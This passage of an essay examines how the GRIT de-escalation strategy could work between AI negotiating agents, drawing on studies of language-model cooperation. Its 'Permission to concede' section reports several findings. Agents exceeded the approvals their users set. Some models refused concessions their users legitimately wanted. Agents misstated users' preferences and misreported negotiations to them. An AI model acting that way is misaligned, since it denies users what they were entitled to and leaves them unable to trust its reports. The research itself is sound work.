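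In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Dereck Piche and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning turned models that began with cooperative habits into opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial models. Training with a version of Advantage Alignment gave higher joint payoffs and agents that greedy partners could not easily exploit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Marissa Weis and colleagues produced cooperation without a special learning rule by training agents against a varied mix of partners. The agents learned to adapt to a partner within a single game, which made them vulnerable to extortion. When each then tried to shape the other's behaviour, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. A concession is most likely to work with a partner that adapts in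 this way, because one that has stopped adjusting its behaviour cannot learn from it.

### How much depends on the prompt

The results of all the experiments on language models depend on how the researchers worded and laid out the task. To measure this effect, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, 30 times for each condition. Every agent received the same description of itself as a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a list or a table. When the paragraph became a descriptive list, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2% to 23.0%.

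They also reworded the game's instructions, for example in moral terms, and changed how the prompt presented earlier rounds. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each alteration caused.

| Model | Layout of the description | Wording of the game | Presentation of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
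| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The presentation of the history mattered least, and its effect was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2. Repeated play magnified the effect of the description's layout. GPT-5.2's cooperation differed between the paragraph and list layouts by an average of 27 points when it played fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and by 75 when it played a copy of itself. Each copy reacted to the other's altered behaviour, so a small initial difference grew. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the effect shrank instead.

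The length of the history can matter more than how it is presented. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested open models from several companies, and some defected when they had no record of earlier rounds. They cooperated most when they could see about five rounds or fewer, and less as the record grew. A long record seems to slow the recovery of trust because old defections stay in view. But a record can also be too short. Das and Dube's ten-round window hid the opponent's cooperative opening.

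Written summaries of past games can also discourage cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou had Claude Opus 4.1 write strategic lessons after a series of short games in which defecting was rewarded, then gave them to agents starting a longer game. Those agents earned an average of 153.6 tokens, compared with 251.1 for agents that had played the same games but received only neutral advice. Many defected from the start because they saw betrayal as inevitable. Making peace with an agent that has a written memory may require changing its summary as well as the other side's behaviour.

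These findings limit what anyone can say about AI agents in general. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that stronger claims should hold across more design variations and more model families. By that standard, Das and Dube's result applies only to one small model, and Zhou and colleagues' only to another. The nuclear simulation covers three models, but each pair met only once in each scenario it played. With a different prompt, the models might use the concessions they left unused.

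A finding is more convincing when differently designed studies agree on it. Payne and Alloui-Cros had models choose each move, and Zúñiga Bolívar had them write whole strategies, yet both studies found Google's models more aggressive than OpenAI's. This ranking does not hold everywhere, though. Zúñiga Bolívar cites an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which older models decided whether to give to others based on reputation. GPT-4o cooperated less than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most.

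## How could the strategy be used between AI agents?

One published AI agent can already choose GRIT as a negotiating instruction. The agent, described in *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), holds a conversation in character while pursuing a private goal. Before each turn it picks one of twelve instructions, including tit-for-tat, hinting at better offers elsewhere, and GRIT. The GRIT instruction, meant for "deadlock or high tension", summarizes Osgood's method in a few sentences.

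A small neural network reads the conversation so far and predicts a grade for each instruction. The system multiplies each instruction's old score by 0.9 and adds the prediction, so recent turns count most. It then picks an instruction at random, with probability proportional to e^(10 × score). High-scoring instructions are picked far more often, but a partner cannot count on facing the same one every time. A second language model grades each turn, and the network learns from the grades.

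Li and colleagues tested the system on Sotopia, a set of simulated social encounters, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing both sides and GPT-4o judging the results. On the 14 hardest scenarios, the average overall score was 3.53 with the system, 3.43 with the best competing method and 3.02 without instructions. The score for the conversation's effect on the relationship improved most, from 1.32 to 2.43 on a scale from −5 to 5.

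These results do not show what GRIT contributes. GRIT's average final score was 3.90, compared with 3.79 for no instruction, 3.92 for tit-for-tat and 4.00 for the two best instructions. But the system picked GRIT where it expected GRIT to do well, so its advantage over no instruction may come from the situations. Li and colleagues removed parts of the selection method one at a time and tried lists of 6 to 48 instructions, but did not test removing only GRIT.

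Their main example is no clearer. A homeowner wants her cousin's partner to leave, and the partner wants to stay. Without instructions, the two repeat themselves until time runs out. With instructions, the partner offers to start looking for another place and asks for a couple more weeks, and the homeowner agrees. Li and colleagues credit GRIT with that concession, but the instruction printed beside it tells the agent to propose arrangements that give each side more of what matters to it, which is closer to a different instruction on the list.

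A concession in these conversations is also only a promise. Yao and colleagues came closer to testing an actual concession, in a game where two producers both earn more if both limit their output. They made one side overproduce in round 6, and the agent on the other side retaliated. In the next round, they cut the first side's output well below the cooperative level, and the agent immediately resumed cooperating. This was a single test with a scripted partner, and the conflict had lasted one round.

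### A procedure for an agent

The procedure proposed below combines Osgood's rules with experimental findings about agents. Only some of its parts have experimental support.

1. Detect a cycle. The agent goes through the full record of its dealings, not only the last ten rounds that Das and Dube's model could see. It looks for cuts that each follow the other side's last cut, and for signs that the other side also preferred the earlier arrangement. If the other side likes things as they are, a concession won't help.
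2. Set a limit on exposure. The agent fixes the most it will lose on unreturned concessions, the largest single step, and what it will never give up. It makes only concessions that it can withdraw at short notice and keeps its means of retaliation out of the exchange.
3. Announce a dated step. The message describes the step as one of a series and welcomes any response. It adds that the agent will defend itself if the other side takes advantage.
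4. Carry out the step on that date, whatever the other side has promised.
5. Check the response. The agent counts deliveries and payments, not friendly or hostile words, and accepts a response of a different kind. If the two sides' records disagree, it asks before it judges.
6. Enlarge, hold or withdraw. After a genuine response, the agent takes a larger step. After silence, it keeps the concession in place and adds another of about the same size in a different area, until it reaches its limit. If the other side exploits the concession, the agent withdraws it and retaliates in proportion.

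The agent should announce its policy but not its limit. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested the effect of disclosing a limit with a simple rule-based negotiator that normally captured 70% of the possible gain from a deal. When Liu added one sentence stating the lowest offer the negotiator could accept, it captured nothing, because the scripted opponent offered exactly that amount. Liu made this opponent harsher than today's language models usually are, but an agent that tells its partner how many unanswered concessions it will make risks being exploited in the same way.

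*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a formula that helps judge whether a response is large enough. Suppose a cooperative act lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*, and each extra act by A leads B to provide *r* more acts in the long run. A then gains *br* − *c* from each extra act, so cooperating more benefits A only if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*.

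The agent should also cap its retaliation. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) models a response that grows with the provocation but levels off below a ceiling. Two sides following such a rule could not escalate indefinitely, the way the United States and China seemed to be doing in April 2025. Pant and Yu tested the model in simulations and against the history of Apple's App Store, but not with AI agents.

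### An illustration with trucks and loading slots

In a fictional example, agent A books loading slots at a warehouse, and agent B assigns trucks for a haulage firm. Each week A can give B up to ten priority slots, and B can give A up to ten priority trucks. Each slot or truck costs the giver $100 and is worth $300 to the receiver. When both agents give ten, each company earns $2,000 a week from the arrangement. Then a truck misses its slot, and each agent concludes from its own records that the other was at fault. They retaliate step by step until each gives only two a week, and each company earns $400.

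A's operator lets it lose up to $1,500 on unreturned concessions and add at most three slots at a time. A may not give away the emergency dock, and it keeps its account with a second haulier. A tells B that it will provide four slots instead of two from Monday, as the first of several steps, and that it would welcome any move in return. Suppose B responds with a concession of its own the following week and continues to reciprocate.

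| Week | A's slots | B's trucks | A's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $200 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | $800 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | $500 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | $1,400 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | $1,100 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | $2,000 |

A earns $6,000 over the six weeks, compared with $2,400 if the quarrel had continued, and is never more than three slots ahead of B. Here *c*/*b* is one third, so A would profit even if B returned only one truck for every two extra slots.

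If B ignores the offer, A keeps providing four slots for three weeks, which costs it $600. A then repeats the invitation and also starts paying B's invoices early, at a cost of $100 a week. After three more weeks, A has lost $1,500 in total, which is less than the quarrel costs it every week, and it announces that both concessions will end. If B will either answer as in the table or never answer, and the contract has 26 weeks to run, A can expect the attempt to save money as long as it thinks B has at least a 4% chance of answering. With ten weeks left, that chance must be at least 13%.

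If B instead takes the extra slots and stops sending trucks, it saves $200 in the first week. A compares its gate records with B's dispatch records to rule out a mistake, then withholds all its priority slots until B sends trucks again. B now earns nothing, down from $400 a week during the quarrel. A adds no further penalty. When B goes back to two trucks, A restores two slots, and after a few weeks A can try a different kind of concession.

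Cheating late does more damage. Suppose B answers until week 5, when A provides ten slots, and then sends no trucks. A loses $1,000 that week and ends up $100 behind where the quarrel would have left it. B makes $700 more than if it had sent seven trucks, but if the old quarrel returns, B gives up $1,600 in every later week. B therefore profits from cheating only if the contract is nearly over, so A should take its larger steps early.

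### How agents differ from governments

Kennedy and Khrushchev had days or weeks to consider each move. Two agents could go through the same exchange in seconds, or retaliate a hundred times before anyone noticed. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, point out that agents make such decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so people can oversee only the policy. The limit on exposure therefore has to cover the whole exchange, since an agent capped at $200 a round could still risk $200,000 in an hour if it played a thousand rounds. The agent should decide how long to wait based on how many chances the other side has had to respond. It should also say why it is waiting, as the experiment by Nishimoto and colleagues suggests.

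Concessions between AI agents are often easier to check, because a delivery log or payment record can confirm them almost at once. Companies could also let partners inspect an agent's rules. Willis and colleagues had three models write strategies in plain language and then as programs, which developers can read and test before use. Publishing A's program would show B that A will return cooperation, but it would also reveal how long A will tolerate silence. A could publish its rule for responding and keep its limit private, though nobody knows whether other agents would trust a program they could only partly read.

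Agents may not need GRIT where software can enforce their promises. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting six language models to cooperate in four games. The best were contracts, in which payments depended on what each player did, and mediators, which chose moves for the players who delegated to them. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. GRIT suits two agents that deal with each other for a long time and have no enforcer they both trust.

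GRIT also needs a partner that the agent can identify. Willis and colleagues describe many users' assistants sharing an online service that slows down when too many of them use it heavily. The assistants are anonymous and cannot talk to each other, so one assistant could not announce that it was going to use the service less, and the others would not notice when it did.

An agent may forget everything between sessions or remember every old offence word for word. *The Memory Curse* reports that longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, and that much of the reduction came from what the records contained. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, the models cooperated far more. Inventing a past would be dishonest, but two agents could agree to work from a short summary that starts with the first concession.

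Forgetting also carries risks. In one of the same experiments, a copy of Llama 4 Scout that remembered two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than the copy it played against, which remembered 80. A company could also exploit a concession, reset its agent and return as an apparently new partner. A can guard against this by recording conduct by company rather than by session. It should also repeat its announcement with every step, in case B no longer has it.

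The number of copies of an agent may matter most. A government that exploits a concession learns about one adversary, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent. A partner that finds out how long one copy keeps conceding without a response can exploit all of them in the same way. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the assistants of higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. But these were group games among anonymous players, where nobody could direct a concession at a particular partner.

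Wolfe and Plotkin modelled 2,500 players who all played one another in pairs and kept adjusting their strategies to earn more. When everyone learned at the same speed, they all ended up always defecting. When the speeds varied enough, they ended up playing generous tit-for-tat. Forgiveness collapsed early in both cases, but the slow learners kept returning cooperation long enough for forgiveness to become profitable again. The players were equations, not language models. If the result carries over, identical copies that learn in step are the worst case, and a company would do better to vary how patient its agents are. All the copies that deal with one partner should also share a single limit, or that partner could collect $1,500 from each.

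### Permission to concede

When an agent makes a concession, it gives up something that belongs to its user. In Liu's tests, simulated users told their agents which offers they could accept without asking, which they had to ask about and which they must never accept. The 17 open models made an agreement or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When the user tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements made afterward met only the old limit. A GRIT exchange can run for weeks, so the agent should check its permission again before every step.

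Instructions alone may not hold an agent to its exposure limit. When Liu added a check in ordinary code to one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the check removed nearly all of the unauthorised agreements, but it could not stop the model from giving away information in its messages. An operator could enforce the limit with similar code. The code could also block any concession that was not on the announced schedule, which would catch an agent that was giving in to pressure.

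Some agents err in the other direction and refuse too much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models that acted for a user while someone else pressed them for information or concessions. Nine harmed the user's interests in fewer than 20% of cases, but three did so in more than half, almost always by refusing things the user legitimately wanted. Such a model might also refuse to make a first concession that its user had approved. Training and careful instructions reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other.

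Agents bargain differently when they can consult a user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some of these, the agent could consult a simulated user. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average and made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. They presented the user's flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17.4% of negotiations, up from 2.9% without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Agents also misreported the negotiation to their users in 13% of cases, with rates ranging from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

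Both habits could make GRIT fail. A might assume that B's refusal reflects the view of B's company when the company would gladly have responded, and B's company might never hear that A had made a concession. Agents could do the equivalent of Osgood's public announcements by telling the people on both sides, as well as the other agent, about each step. Pan and colleagues used simulated users, so real users may notice more or less than theirs did.

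### A test against generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat is an alternative to GRIT, since its random forgiveness can also end mutual escalation. In the example of the slots and trucks, the highest safe forgiveness rate is 1 − *c*/*b*, or two thirds. At that rate, if B never responds, A would provide ten slots instead of two in about two weeks out of three, which would cost it an extra $800 each time. Over six weeks it would lose about $3,200, more than twice what it would lose with GRIT. But if B copies A's last move, generous tit-for-tat would restore full service in two or three weeks, while GRIT would take six. The better choice depends on the mix of partners and on how real agents react to announcements.

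An experiment could use this game, with a 98% chance after each round that another follows. Language models from several companies would play B, and a program would play A so that A followed its rule exactly. In 5% of rounds, an error would change one player's move. The game would begin with 20 rounds of mutual cuts, and A would then follow one of five rules.

| A's rule | Messages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
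| GRIT | Announces each step | Test the full strategy |
| GRIT | None | Show whether announcements matter |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 2/3 of cuts | Announces its rule | Show whether small steps matter |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 2/3 of cuts | None | Test the standard version |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 0.31 of cuts | Announces its rule | Match GRIT's $1,500 loss against a silent partner |

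Both strategies need versions with messages, to avoid the uneven comparison in Lindskold's 1978 experiment. The wording of the task also has to vary, because it changed cooperation so much in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. Testing every combination of their three layouts and three framings with five rules and four models, 30 times each, would take 5,400 games.

The main result would be A's earnings after losses to exploitation. The researchers should also record how long the two sides take to restore full service and whether full service lasts despite the errors. *SODE* (2026) suggests also measuring how much more often a model cooperates with a generous partner than with an extortionate one. If the difference is near zero, the model treats both alike, so neither strategy could teach it to reciprocate.

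A second stage would test whether copies of a model could learn together to exploit GRIT. After each game, the models playing B would write notes for the next, and a hundred copies would share these notes over 20 games. If the copies learned to stay silent until A reached its limit, GRIT's early success would fade. The researchers could then test whether randomly varying A's limit prevents this.

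GRIT would justify its extra complexity only if, with most models and wordings, the announcing version earned A more than both announcing versions of generous tit-for-tat. If GRIT did just as well without messages, announcements would not matter much to agents, even though they are the part of the strategy with the best laboratory support among people.
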